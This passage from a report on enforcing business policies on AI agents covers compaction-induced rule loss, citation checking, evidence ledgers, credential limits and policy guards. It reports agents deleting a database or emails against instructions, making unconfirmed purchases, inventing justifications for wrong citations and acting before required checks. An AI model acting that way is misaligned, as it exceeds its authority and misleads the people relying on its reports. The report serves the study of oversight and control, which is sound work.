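A more serious problem arises when the software shortens a long session. A model can take in only so much text, so when a session nears the limit, the software has a model summarise the older part and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The summary usually keeps the task and its progress but often leaves out the rules.

Chen describes how this happens with an office assistant that must never email anyone outside the company. Early in the session, it refuses to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer. Later, the software compacts the session into a summary that omits the rule. When someone asks again, the assistant sends the contract.

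Across the seven models Chen tested, the violation rate was 0% with the full conversation and 30% after compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary. All the violations after compaction occurred in episodes where the summary had omitted the rule, and the rate in those episodes was 38%. The model that wrote the summary affected the violation rate more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes after its own summaries and in 53% after summaries by DeepSeek's model.

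Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, by 50 percentage points. Violations of prohibitions that models learn in training, such as the ban on disclosing someone's social security number, rose by only 6 points. A $500 refund limit belongs in the first group because a model can get it only from its context.

The shop can avoid much of this by putting standing rules in the system prompt, provided its software leaves that prompt intact. When Chen put the rules there for three of the models, compaction caused no extra violations. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 points when the same rules came from the user, 45 when they came from the agent's stored memory and 33 when a tool returned them. The rules at risk are therefore those that arrive during the case. A customer may write "don't send the replacement until I'm back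 from holiday", a supervisor may add a note, or the agent may look up a page of the policy.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an instruction of this kind. They asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but to do nothing until told. In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction, although each session ran to about 100,000 tokens. After compaction it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

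When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still made unauthorised deletions in 13 sessions, probably because a summary can change the task as well as omit the rule. In one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the agent's job had been to suggest deletions, but the summary described it as deleting promotional emails.

A standard test of an agent's abilities may miss all this, and a team that tracks only finished tasks would not notice it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction barely changed the scores of models with large context limits, while about one rule in three was missing after the first summary and two in three after the tenth. In real coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone disappeared six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

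### An instruction to change nothing

In 2025 an AI coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live one a business runs on, although its instructions forbade this. Baracaldo cites this deletion against "Pretty Please" enforcement. The rule was very simple, and following it didn't require the assistant to compare amounts or interpret a clause.

Rabanser and colleagues list the deletion with two other real-world failures. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the required confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Three incidents are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that the failures in simulated tests also happen with real systems.

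With the database permissions Baracaldo recommends, the deletion would have failed whatever caused it. The instruction would still have been useful, because it could have kept the assistant from spending time trying.

### What prompts do well

Rules in a prompt are easy to add and have a large effect, as both PolicyGym and Chen's tests show. The rules that Chen re-inserted after compaction came to about 47 tokens, or a few lines of text, while a hard control for one of them might need a new database field and several weeks of a programmer's time.

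Prompts can also include rules that nobody knows how to write as code. The shop can tell its agent to apologise only once, to ask a confused customer one question at a time, and to explain a refusal without implying that the customer is lying. A clause about hardship can list the questions to ask before an employee decides. These rules are useful even though they would not stop a determined fraudster.

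Prompt rules usually work better when the model improves, without further work by the company. In Barres and colleagues' tests in mid-2025, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, scores 99.3% according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, so that part of the test can no longer distinguish the best models. Models have more room to improve on other parts. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists Sierra's own results for Qwen3.5 from early 2026, which were 84% on retail tasks and 82% on airline tasks. On the banking tasks, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at the start of December 2026 was 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max. That is about twice the best result in March, but the model still failed nearly half the tasks.

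These scores measure task completion, which has improved faster than reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer rule violations in the most recent models, but consistency from run to run improved little over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

### Which prompt designs help

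Formatting matters little, though much of the usual advice on prompts concerns it. Eliav wrote the same rules as a bulleted list in markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists), plain text, ordinary prose and a table, and no format was consistently best. The large differences were specific to one model. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of following its 40 rules was 18 percentage points lower when they were written as prose instead of plain text, while the other four models' rates barely changed.

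Placement had larger effects, but they also depended on the model. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 6.6 points better when the rules were in the user's message than when they were in the system prompt, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did 8.7 points worse. Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. In a real agent, the system prompt is usually the better choice anyway because of compaction.

When Barres and colleagues rewrote their telecom policy as step-by-step workflows, both models they tested did slightly better. The rewritten policy made results worse when the agent already had the correct sequence of actions, perhaps because two sets of directions were confusing. The gain from rewriting the policy is too small for a company to rely on a better-written procedure instead of enforcing the order of steps.

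Restoring rules after compaction has a much larger effect. Chen's method keeps the rules outside the text that the software summarises and adds them back every time. It cut violations from 30% to 0%, including in tests where a hostile document tried to make the summary omit the rule. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract users' instructions and attach them to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions, compared with an average of 17% in ordinary summaries. The models then chose the compliant action in 93% to 96% of test questions. Both methods restore only the text of the rule, so compliance still depends on the model.

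If a second model checks the agent's calls, the wording of its prompt matters too. *AgentPolicyForge* tested Qwen3-14B without additional training in the familiar settings. When asked only for a verdict, the model let through 24.5% of violating requests and blocked 10.7% of legitimate ones. Those rates fell to 16.1% and 7.7% when it had to name the relevant clause and the evidence first, then decide in a second step. When it gave the clause, the evidence and the decision in a single answer, it let through 19.6% of violating requests but blocked only 3.6% of legitimate ones. A business would choose the two-step version if its main concern is wrong payments, or the single answer if it is more worried about angering customers by blocking legitimate requests.

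None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Some effects even reverse direction between models, so a company that replaces its model should rerun its own cases, several times each, before relying on the old prompt.

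## Requiring evidence before the agent answers or acts

An evidence requirement holds back a claim or an action until it is supported by a recorded source that someone else can check. A company can write the requirement into the prompt, for example "cite the policy page for every answer", but it then fails in the same ways as any other prompt rule. The control is stronger when something outside the model checks that the requirement is met.

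Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer and linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted it. Software that enforced an evidence requirement only by checking that the link worked would have accepted the answer.

### What "supported" can mean

The word "supported" covers three demands, and each needs a different check.

| Demand | In a court filing | In a refund | What can check it |
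| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The source exists | A legal database has the cited case under that name and number | The shop's database has the order | Code, by lookup |
| The source supports the claim | The case backs the legal point for which the filing cites it | The photograph shows a cracked machine | A model or a person; code can check exact quotations, amounts and dates |
| The agent established the facts before acting | The agent confirmed the court and the deadline before it filed | The agent looked up this order before it paid | Code, if software logged the lookups and somebody listed the facts the action needs |

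Whether a source supports a claim is the hardest of these to check. Code can find a quotation in a court judgment, but it can't determine whether a ruling about late deliveries supports an argument about damaged ones.

Checking that the agent established the facts first requires a log of what the tools returned and when, and a list of facts that someone with authority over the policy has approved. The check doesn't depend on insight into the model's reasoning.

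### Citations to cases that do not exist

Most of the evidence on false citations comes from legal work, because courts publish their complaints about them. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving invented material.

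That figure comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. The latest exact count comes from the company Vaquill, which found 2,184 cases in the 10 October 2026 version, including 1,492 in the United States. An older copy of Charlotin's page listed 1,352 cases.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented content. It also includes some decisions, chosen by Charlotin's own judgement, where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database is good evidence that the problem continued after the publicity around *Mata*, and that many people still file documents without doing a lookup that would take minutes.

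It cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. It also omits errors that no judge noticed, and a growing count may reflect more AI use, more suspicious judges or a more thorough search. Most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks, so the total is weak evidence about law firms. The same limits apply to national lists such as the barrister Matthew Lee's, which had reached 100 suspected or confirmed British cases by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

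To measure how often ChatGPT invents case citations, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of its default model and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. The rate of invented citations fell from around 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

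Newer models also put more citations in each document and used less famous cases, which take longer to verify. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.1, but the rise after 2024 is a reason not to assume that the next one will solve the problem.

A lookup would catch every error of this kind if the database were complete, but free databases are not. In a later part of the study, 132 genuine citations returned nothing from CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 65.9% of them as invented, and GPT-5 marked 25.0%. A filing tool should therefore treat "not found" as "not yet verified" and try a second database before it labels a case as invented.

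### Real cases, wrong claims

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who discovered that his filing quoted sentences the cited decisions did not contain. His correction only deleted the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the decisions. The decisions were real, so a database lookup would have found nothing wrong. His firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the firm was not sanctioned.

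Liu and colleagues tested whether a second model could catch such errors, using 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are summaries of court rulings written by language models, and most of these summaries are wrong. Each system had to pick out the faulty passages and had access to CourtListener and the web.

They scored the systems by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong passages that the system flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't score well by flagging everything.

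Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, had the best F1, at 68.8%. Its precision was 76.1% and its recall 62.8%, so about a quarter of its flags were false and it missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5, in a search loop that the team built, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 55.0%. A firm whose lawyers read every flag might still prefer GPT-5, because F1 weights missed errors and false alarms equally, while a missed error is worse in court.

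The share of errors each system caught varied widely by type:

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Wrong page numbers had the lowest recall in five of the six systems that Liu and colleagues ran as agents, which does not quite support their conclusion that misrepresented content is the hardest error to detect. Much of the difficulty with page numbers comes from limited access. For many cases, only paid databases have the page numbers, and about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Buying access would help more with page errors than with misrepresentation, because a system can have the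 whole opinion and still misjudge it.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested fourteen model configurations on real citations from court opinions and briefs, and removed the access problem by giving each model the text of the cited page. The models detected 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma swapped in an unrelated case. When he changed only the page within the same case, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with 84% to 88% of the test's labels, so in some of the apparent misses the new page probably still supported the statement it was cited for.

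GPT-5 invented a justification for about two-thirds of the errors it missed. In one example, Verma changed the page number in a citation to a securities ruling about a Trump casino from 364, which was correct, to 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified this with a quotation that does not appear on the page. A reviewer who reads only GPT-5's explanation would be falsely reassured.

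A text search could have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 failed to notice that the cited page was wrong and the passage contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. The search should allow for some differences, such as brackets and ellipses, but it takes almost no compute and should run before any model checks the citation.

A stricter prompt made the models more likely to flag citations in general, including valid ones, so it helped less than the higher detection rates suggest. When the prompt asked for proof on the page itself, GPT-5 caught 69% of the wrong pages in opinions, up from 56%, but its false alarms on valid citations also rose, from 12% to 17%. Both rates rose for every other model too.

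*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reports much better scores on an easier task. The test uses 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. The model receives each claim with the full decision and must classify the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by it. The best of seven models, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. It apparently also wrote the claims, which may have helped it.

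Across all seven models, the most common dangerous error was accepting claims that the cited decision did not address. The models accepted 15.4% of these, against 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted. Some of the unaddressed claims were true as general law. One described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", when the decision gave only the number of the statute. The models had filled in what the statute covered from their training. This is useful in research, but it is an error in a citation check, where the decision itself must support the claim.

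All seven models misjudged the same claim in only eight cases. Asking several models and sending disagreements to a lawyer might therefore catch more errors, but it would also send the lawyer every model's false alarms. Demir and Canbaz did not test this approach.

Older articles on legal AI often quote error rates of 17% to 33%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* traces these rates to tests of commercial legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues published in 2025. The products and their underlying models have changed since then. The three 2026 benchmarks tested general-purpose models as citation checkers, so they do not provide a new error rate for those products. They show that confirming that a real case supports the argument is still harder than detecting an invented case, which has become fairly easy.

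### Medical answers

Models answering medical questions also cite sources that don't fully support their claims. In the SourceCheckup test, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 800 health questions and compared the statements in each answer with the sources cited for them. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. With GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is today.

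*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how systems record agents' work. It cites SourceCheckup to support the more general point that a citation written by a model is the model's own report about its evidence, and may name a source that does not support the statement beside it.

A clinic that uses an agent to draft replies to patients' questions about their medicines can require the agent to quote the exact sentence it relies on from the drug's label. Code can then confirm that the current label contains that sentence, and a nurse can judge whether it answers the patient's question. The nurse reads one sentence instead of a forty-page document.

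### The evidence ledger

An agent needs evidence for its actions as well as its words. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with an evidence ledger, a running record of what the agent has established. Each entry links a fact to the tool call that returned it and to the person, object or state it describes.

Let R(a) be the set of facts that an action a requires. Under their rule, the action is supported only if every fact in R(a) was in the ledger before the agent acted. A fact in the database doesn't count if the agent never looked it up.

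Suppose a customer has two charges, C1 and C2, both for $49.99, and wants a refund of C2 as a duplicate. The agent looks up only C1, sees $49.99 and refunds C2. The amount is right, the refund is allowed and the payment goes through, so a test that compares the final database with the correct one would pass this run. The run fails the ledger check because the lookup of C1 established nothing about C2, and the agent would have issued the same refund if C2 had been a separate purchase.

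The results of earlier actions also count as facts. If a refund returns the identifier R42 and the next step is to notify the customer, the notice must use R42 and not the identifier of another refund.

The test set, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas including customer service, legal and financial work, and healthcare. The team wrote a list of required facts for each case and hid it from the agents. Ordinary code replayed each run and checked it against the list. People reviewed 300 of the code's verdicts on individual actions and disagreed with five.

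Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each ran in two agent programs. The best of the ten set-ups completed 67.2% of the cases and the worst 37.7%. In the cases that called for one action, between 37% and 67% of the agents that tried to act did so before finishing the required checks. When agents finished the checks first, nine of the ten set-ups got the action right in at least 93% of runs.

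The models were much better at judging an action than at preparing one. Three set-ups, given all the evidence and a valid proposed action, correctly approved it in 95% to 99% of 100 cases. When they had to find the evidence and take the action themselves, they completed 28% to 52% of the same cases. A company that tests its agent by showing it complete files and asking whether to pay will overestimate how often the agent can complete a case itself.

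In one failed compliance task, Claude Opus 5 submitted a daily report, archived the receipt and created a task for the next deadline. It then tried to close the filing, but the simulator rejected the step because the ledger had no credited lookup of the legal rule that the case required. The first three actions had already gone through, so evidence requirements have to attach to each action. A single check at the end comes too late to stop the earlier ones.

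### A ledger for the espresso machine

In SafeActBench the ledger only scores runs, but a shop could use the same design to block payments. Suppose the customer with the cracked $620 espresso machine bought two of them, one for home on order 1041 and one for the office on order 1058. The office machine is the broken one. Before the payment tool releases any money, code looks for these entries:

| Required fact | Where the entry must come from | What it must match |
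| --- | --- | --- |
| The order belongs to this customer | Login record and order database | This customer, order 1058 |
| The customer paid $620 | Payment database | Order 1058 |
| No earlier refund has used up the amount | Refund records | Order 1058, at the moment of payment |
| A photograph is on file | Upload system | Order 1058 |
| The customer turned down a replacement | The saved choice on the form | Order 1058, this claim |
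| A supervisor approved the refund | Approval system | Order 1058 and $620 |

If the agent looks up order 1041 by mistake, it will see the right product and price. Without the last column, the refund would go through and probably be correct, but it would also go through if the shop had already refunded order 1058 last week.

Entries also go out of date. Suppose the agent reads the refund records at 10 a.m., a colleague refunds $100 at noon, and the supervisor approves the case at 2 p.m. The 10 a.m. entry was correct when software wrote it, but it can't support a payment of $620 at 2 p.m. The simplest remedy is for the payment tool to read the refund records again just before it pays. In tests by Lin and colleagues, their scoring code rejected all 20 runs that relied on evidence about the wrong thing and all 30 that relied on outdated evidence.

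The photograph entry shows only that a file exists. If the policy requires visible damage, a separate entry needs to record whether the photograph shows it and which model or employee made that judgement.

### Who fills in the ledger

A ledger that the agent can fill in without any outside check is no more reliable than a prompt rule. In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of record: those that software produces as it runs, those that a model or person judges afterwards, and those that the agent reports about itself. They rate the last kind the weakest. A ledger can hold all three if it labels each entry by kind, and the payment tool can then ignore the agent's own reports.

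The code that gates an agent's actions also has to check that the lookup tool returned the right record, not only that the agent called the tool. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and reran three of the set-ups. The agents still acted in about half the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have returned the record, so a gate that checked only for the call would have let them proceed.

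Warning the agents in the prompt that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe had no clear effect. Oddly, the agents acted less often when the requester claimed that somebody had already checked the missing record (6 to 10 of the 43 cases, down from 20 to 23).

The team also built two versions of a program that keeps a ledger while the agent works. In one, software automatically collected much of the evidence for tasks with several actions. Success rose in all ten set-ups, though by one percentage point or less in seven. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was in one of the weakest set-ups.

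In the other version, the agent chose what to look up and judged whether the entries supported the action, while software checked only that the cited entries existed. On the interactive tasks, Qwen3.8's success rate rose from 62% to 74%, but Claude Opus 5's fell from 63% to 54%. Neither version enforced a list of required facts, because the agents were not allowed to see one. A shop has such a list once somebody has translated its policy into one, so these results do not predict how well a gate on payments would work.

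### When the evidence is missing

When evidence is missing, the agent should usually try to get it first, for example by asking for a missing photograph. It should refuse when it has checked and the condition is not met, such as when the order has already been refunded in full. In the SafeActBench cases where the correct result was to take no action, agents stopped before completing the required checks in 22% to 63% of runs. Because no money moved, these errors would not appear in a log of payments, yet some of these customers might have had a valid claim. Code can require evidence for a refusal just as it does for a payment.

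Omitting unsupported claims suits documents and replies. A draft brief can lose one unsupported argument and keep the other five, and a support agent can explain the return period while leaving out a warranty claim that it could not find in the policy. The agent has to remove the whole claim. The lawyer who deleted only the quotation marks left the unsupported claim in place. Partial action rarely suits payments, because half a refund is a different decision from a full one and the customer may not have agreed to it.

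Passing the case to a person makes sense when the sources conflict or the question needs judgement, and the person should also be told what evidence is missing, such as "no photograph for order 1058; customer sent one for 1041". Reviewing these cases takes the person's time, and most of it may go on false alarms. In a brief with 40 citations, one of which points to the wrong page, GPT-5 would have a 77% chance of catching the bad one and would also flag about six good ones, at the rates Verma measured on briefs. The stricter prompt raises the chance to 91% and the false alarms to about nine. Claude Opus 4.6 with the ordinary prompt would flag only two good citations, but it would miss the bad one almost half the time.

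For a court filing, the lawyer must verify all 40 citations, flagged or not, whichever setting is used. The flags still help the lawyer decide which cases to open first.

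## Limiting which actions the agent can take

A limit on actions applies whether or not an action has a sound basis, unlike an evidence requirement, which checks for one. If the shop never gives its agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, no order record, photograph or persuasive message can make the agent change one.

### From the outside in

The shop can set limits at four levels, and each level needs more information than the one outside it.

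The outermost limit is the list of tools the agent can use. The shop's agent has to find orders and pay refunds, but it doesn't need to edit prices or export the customer list. The shop should leave those tools out, even if they come in the same software package. A tool may also do more than its description covers. *ToolGuardian* (2026) presents a system that compares a tool's declared behaviour with its observed behaviour to decide whether to admit it, before any rules about individual calls apply.

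Credentials further limit what the agent can do. These are the keys or passwords that identify the caller to another system and determine what the caller may do. The shop could use a payment key that can issue refunds on its own sales and nothing else. The software that carries out tool calls should hold the key and attach it to each request, so the key never appears in the text the model receives. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) proposes giving each agent a portable credential, a kind of passport, that software checks before every call.

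The third level limits which records the agent can open. An agent with the right tool and a valid key can still open the wrong customer's order, so the lookup tool should take the customer's identity from the login session, not from the model, and return only that customer's orders.

The innermost limits are conditions on a particular call, such as its amount, the date, or the status of the order. They are the most precise limits and take the most work to write. The outer limits are less precise. Removing the refund tool, for example, prevents correct refunds as well as incorrect ones. It makes sense to set the outer limits as tightly as the job allows and use conditions for finer distinctions.

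A condition can also depend on where a value came from. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an invoice may supply the amount of a payment, but that the user or the organisation must authorise the operation and the recipient. This is a sensible default, but it can block legitimate payments. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a similar rule on simulated banking tasks, and the rule stopped the agent from paying a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

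### Why a credential limit survives a misled model

Suppose the model treats a $4,000 refund as approved, either through its own error or because somebody misled it. It requests the payment, perhaps with a convincing explanation. The payment company's system rejects the request regardless of the explanation, because the agent's key has a limit of $1,000 per refund. No text that reaches the model can raise this limit, because it is set in the payment company's system and the agent has no key that can change it.

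Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, treat the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and they enforce policy entirely outside it. Their guarantee doesn't cover a policy that lets the agent alter the policy or the program that enforces it, as happens when an organization gives its agent an administrator's key.

The ceiling also applies to every program that uses the key, including a second agent whose calls bypass the guard in the chat software.

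The ceiling cannot make the agent's decisions correct. A misled agent can still pay $400 to a customer who is owed nothing, and it can do so repeatedly unless the key also has a daily limit. For such cases, the shop needs conditions on the call itself.

### Three kinds of violation

*AgentPolicyForge* gives a formal definition that matches these levels fairly well. Let c be a proposed call, with a tool and its arguments, and s the state of the records before the call. A policy consists of a set T of permitted tools, a set R of permitted resources and a set C of conditions. The call breaks the policy if any of three tests is positive. The examples assume a bank whose agent may transfer up to $500 between a customer's own accounts.

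| Violation | Formal test | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden tool | tool ∉ T | The agent calls a tool that closes accounts |
| Unmet condition | some φ in C is false for the arguments and s | The agent transfers $620 |
| Unauthorised resource | resources(c) ⊄ R | The agent transfers $300 out of another customer's account |

A list of permitted tools and a check on account ownership would allow the $620 transfer, because the tool is on the list and both accounts belong to the customer. Only the condition φ, "amount ≤ 500", blocks it. A condition counts as true whenever it doesn't apply to the call, so the transfer limit doesn't affect a balance enquiry.

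A limit that covers a period of time depends on the state s. If the policy allows $500 of transfers a day, the condition becomes "amount + today's earlier transfers ≤ 500", much like the shop's limit on an order's total refunds. The definition still applies to each call separately, so a series of permitted calls can add up to a forbidden result.

### Guards in ordinary code

A programmer can write the check for a single limit in a few lines. A policy with dozens of rules takes much longer, and several groups have tried using a model to write the code.

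Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, a paper from IBM, built a system called ToolGuard. Its preparation happens before the agent goes live:

1. A model searches the policy document and links each rule to the tool it governs.
2. For each rule, the model writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't.
3. The model turns the examples into tests, then writes guard code and revises it until it passes them or runs out of attempts.

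A person who knows the policy can review the links and the code. A tool's guard runs just before each call to that tool. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan.

Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand to check the quality of the code. The best model's guards passed 82% of them on average when people had linked the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model had. With the automatic version, success on 22 simulated airline tasks rose from 45% to 68.5% on a single trial, and from 23% to 50% over all ten trials. In every task the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the results provide little evidence of how often the guards block legitimate requests.

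Langflow, a tool for building agents, offers ToolGuard as a beta feature, according to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*. *interwhen* (2026) generates checks in a similar way, and one of its example checks would suit the shop. It runs before the agent cancels an order and takes the order, the payment source and the refund target as inputs.

The wording of a check determines what happens when information is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish prohibitions, which block a call while some fact is true, from preconditions, which block it until some fact is true. Suppose the shop's fraud records are offline. Under the prohibition "no refund while the account is under fraud review", the payment goes through because no review can be found. The precondition "no refund until a fraud check has come back clear" would block it, so preconditions are usually the safer choice for payments.

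### Logic solvers

A logic solver is a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) used a solver called Z3 to check an airline agent's tool calls against a policy, which they wrote as logical formulas. When the agent proposed a call, software added the facts of the case to the formulas, and Z3 checked whether the call was compatible with them. If it wasn't, the agent received a minimal set of conflicting conditions and had up to three chances to revise its plan.

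This control is hard only from the solver, Z3, onwards, because a second model supplies the facts. That model, GPT-4o in this test, reads the conversation and the call's arguments and fills in values such as the customer's reason for cancelling. If it fills in the wrong reason, Z3 reaches a valid conclusion from a false premise.

In 50 airline tasks run four times each with GPT-4.1 as the agent, adding the solver reduced the share of invalid calls among those that changed a booking from about half to 29%. But the agent also made fewer correct changes, and overall task success rose only slightly. An invalid share of 29% is still high for a verification method. Errors in the extracted facts and gaps in the formulas could each explain part of it.

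The formulas were difficult to get right. When a model wrote them without help, they had syntax errors. When it could repair its errors, the formulas ran but left out many rules. A commercial tool from Amazon covered about 95% of the policy, by a model's estimate, but many of its rules were too loose. For example, the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The tool encoded this as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancellation is allowed", but omitted the condition that later cancellations need some other ground. A human reader would infer that condition, but the solver applied only the encoded rule and permitted cancellations that the policy forbids. Winston and colleagues eventually corrected the formulas by hand.

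### Rules about what happened earlier

Some limits depend on the history of the case. Palumbo and colleagues' system, first known as PCAS and now called FORGE, records each message, tool call and result as an event, together with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, the system checks the record against rules in Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. One of their examples is a single line:

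Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).

The Datalog policy blocks a protected call if the record contains no approval for it. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so an approval that nobody recorded counts as no approval. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the denial takes precedence.

The links between events allow finer rules than a plain list of past calls. An email to an outsider may be harmless if its text depends only on public documents, but dangerous if the text depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. The rule also covers indirect dependencies, through any number of intermediate steps.

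Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the share of successful trials from 58% to 98% on six selected airline and retail tasks, with 90 trials in each condition. The effect is large, but it comes from a few hand-picked tasks and a carefully written policy, so it does not show what a typical company would get. FORGE has particular trouble with natural language. To check conditions such as "the customer agreed", its published airline policy searches the messages for listed keywords, so it misses customers who agree in other words.

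Other systems check more than one action at a time. *Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's whole plan before the first call runs, and *PolicyGuide* guides the whole workflow.

### Translating a policy into verified rules

Writing formal rules by hand doesn't scale well to long policies, so Mondl, Maisel and Brock automated the translation in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (June 2026). They work at Sondera, which publishes software for enforcing such rules. One model drafts rules in Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon. Ordinary software then checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect, and a second model compares the rules with the original text. The drafting model revises the rules until they pass.

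The software proves only that the "verified" rules are well formed and consistent with one another. The second model judges whether each rule means the same as the sentence it came from.

Mondl and colleagues applied the method to a made-up policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Another team had coded 23 of those rules by hand, and the automatic version covered more. Of the recorded runs in which an agent tried to change a record during an ordinary task, the rules blocked between 94% and 100%, depending on the agent's set-up. The paper does not report accuracy, such as the share of rules that match the policy.

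A hospital could not use an agent whose changes nearly always fail. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high failure rate to broader coverage of the policy. They may be right, because the two most frequently triggered rules require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before it writes anything, and the recorded agents had mostly not done so. Unlike a recorded agent, a live one could read the refusal, ask for confirmation and try again. But rules that are far too strict would produce the same figures, and the test did not measure how much useful work the agent could still do.

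Yu and colleagues, at the software company Corners, counted the errors a model made when translating airline and retail policies into candidate rules. They checked each rule against the list of tools and their arguments, and found structural defects in 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail candidates. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so no user could ever have logged in. Another candidate required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status.

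After automatic repairs, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. Among calls that changed a record, the share that broke the encoded rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail tasks. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the confirmation rule, and a more lenient reading gives 36.8%. Airline task success also rose when the score required two to four successful trials. The agent ran on a fairly small open model that often broke rules, so a stronger agent would gain less.

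### A checker that reads the conversation

A guard that sees only a tool call's arguments cannot tell whether the customer agreed to the action. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a second model that reads the conversation as well. The agent can look up information unchecked, but when it proposes a change, the second model receives the call, the full conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool, which another model wrote in advance. The second model marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it returns a short message naming the missing step, such as offering travel insurance.

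The main test used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-Bench. The agent should refuse in 24 of them and make a change in the other 26. Each task ran four times, and the score is pass^4, the share of tasks that succeeded every time. All the agents had the policy in their prompts, and the checker always used the same model as the agent.

| Agent | Control added to the prompt | pass^4 | Refusal tasks passed (of 24) | Action tasks passed (of 26) |
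| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | None | 0.46 | 18 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 0.52 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 0.72 | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 0.78 | 24 | 15 |
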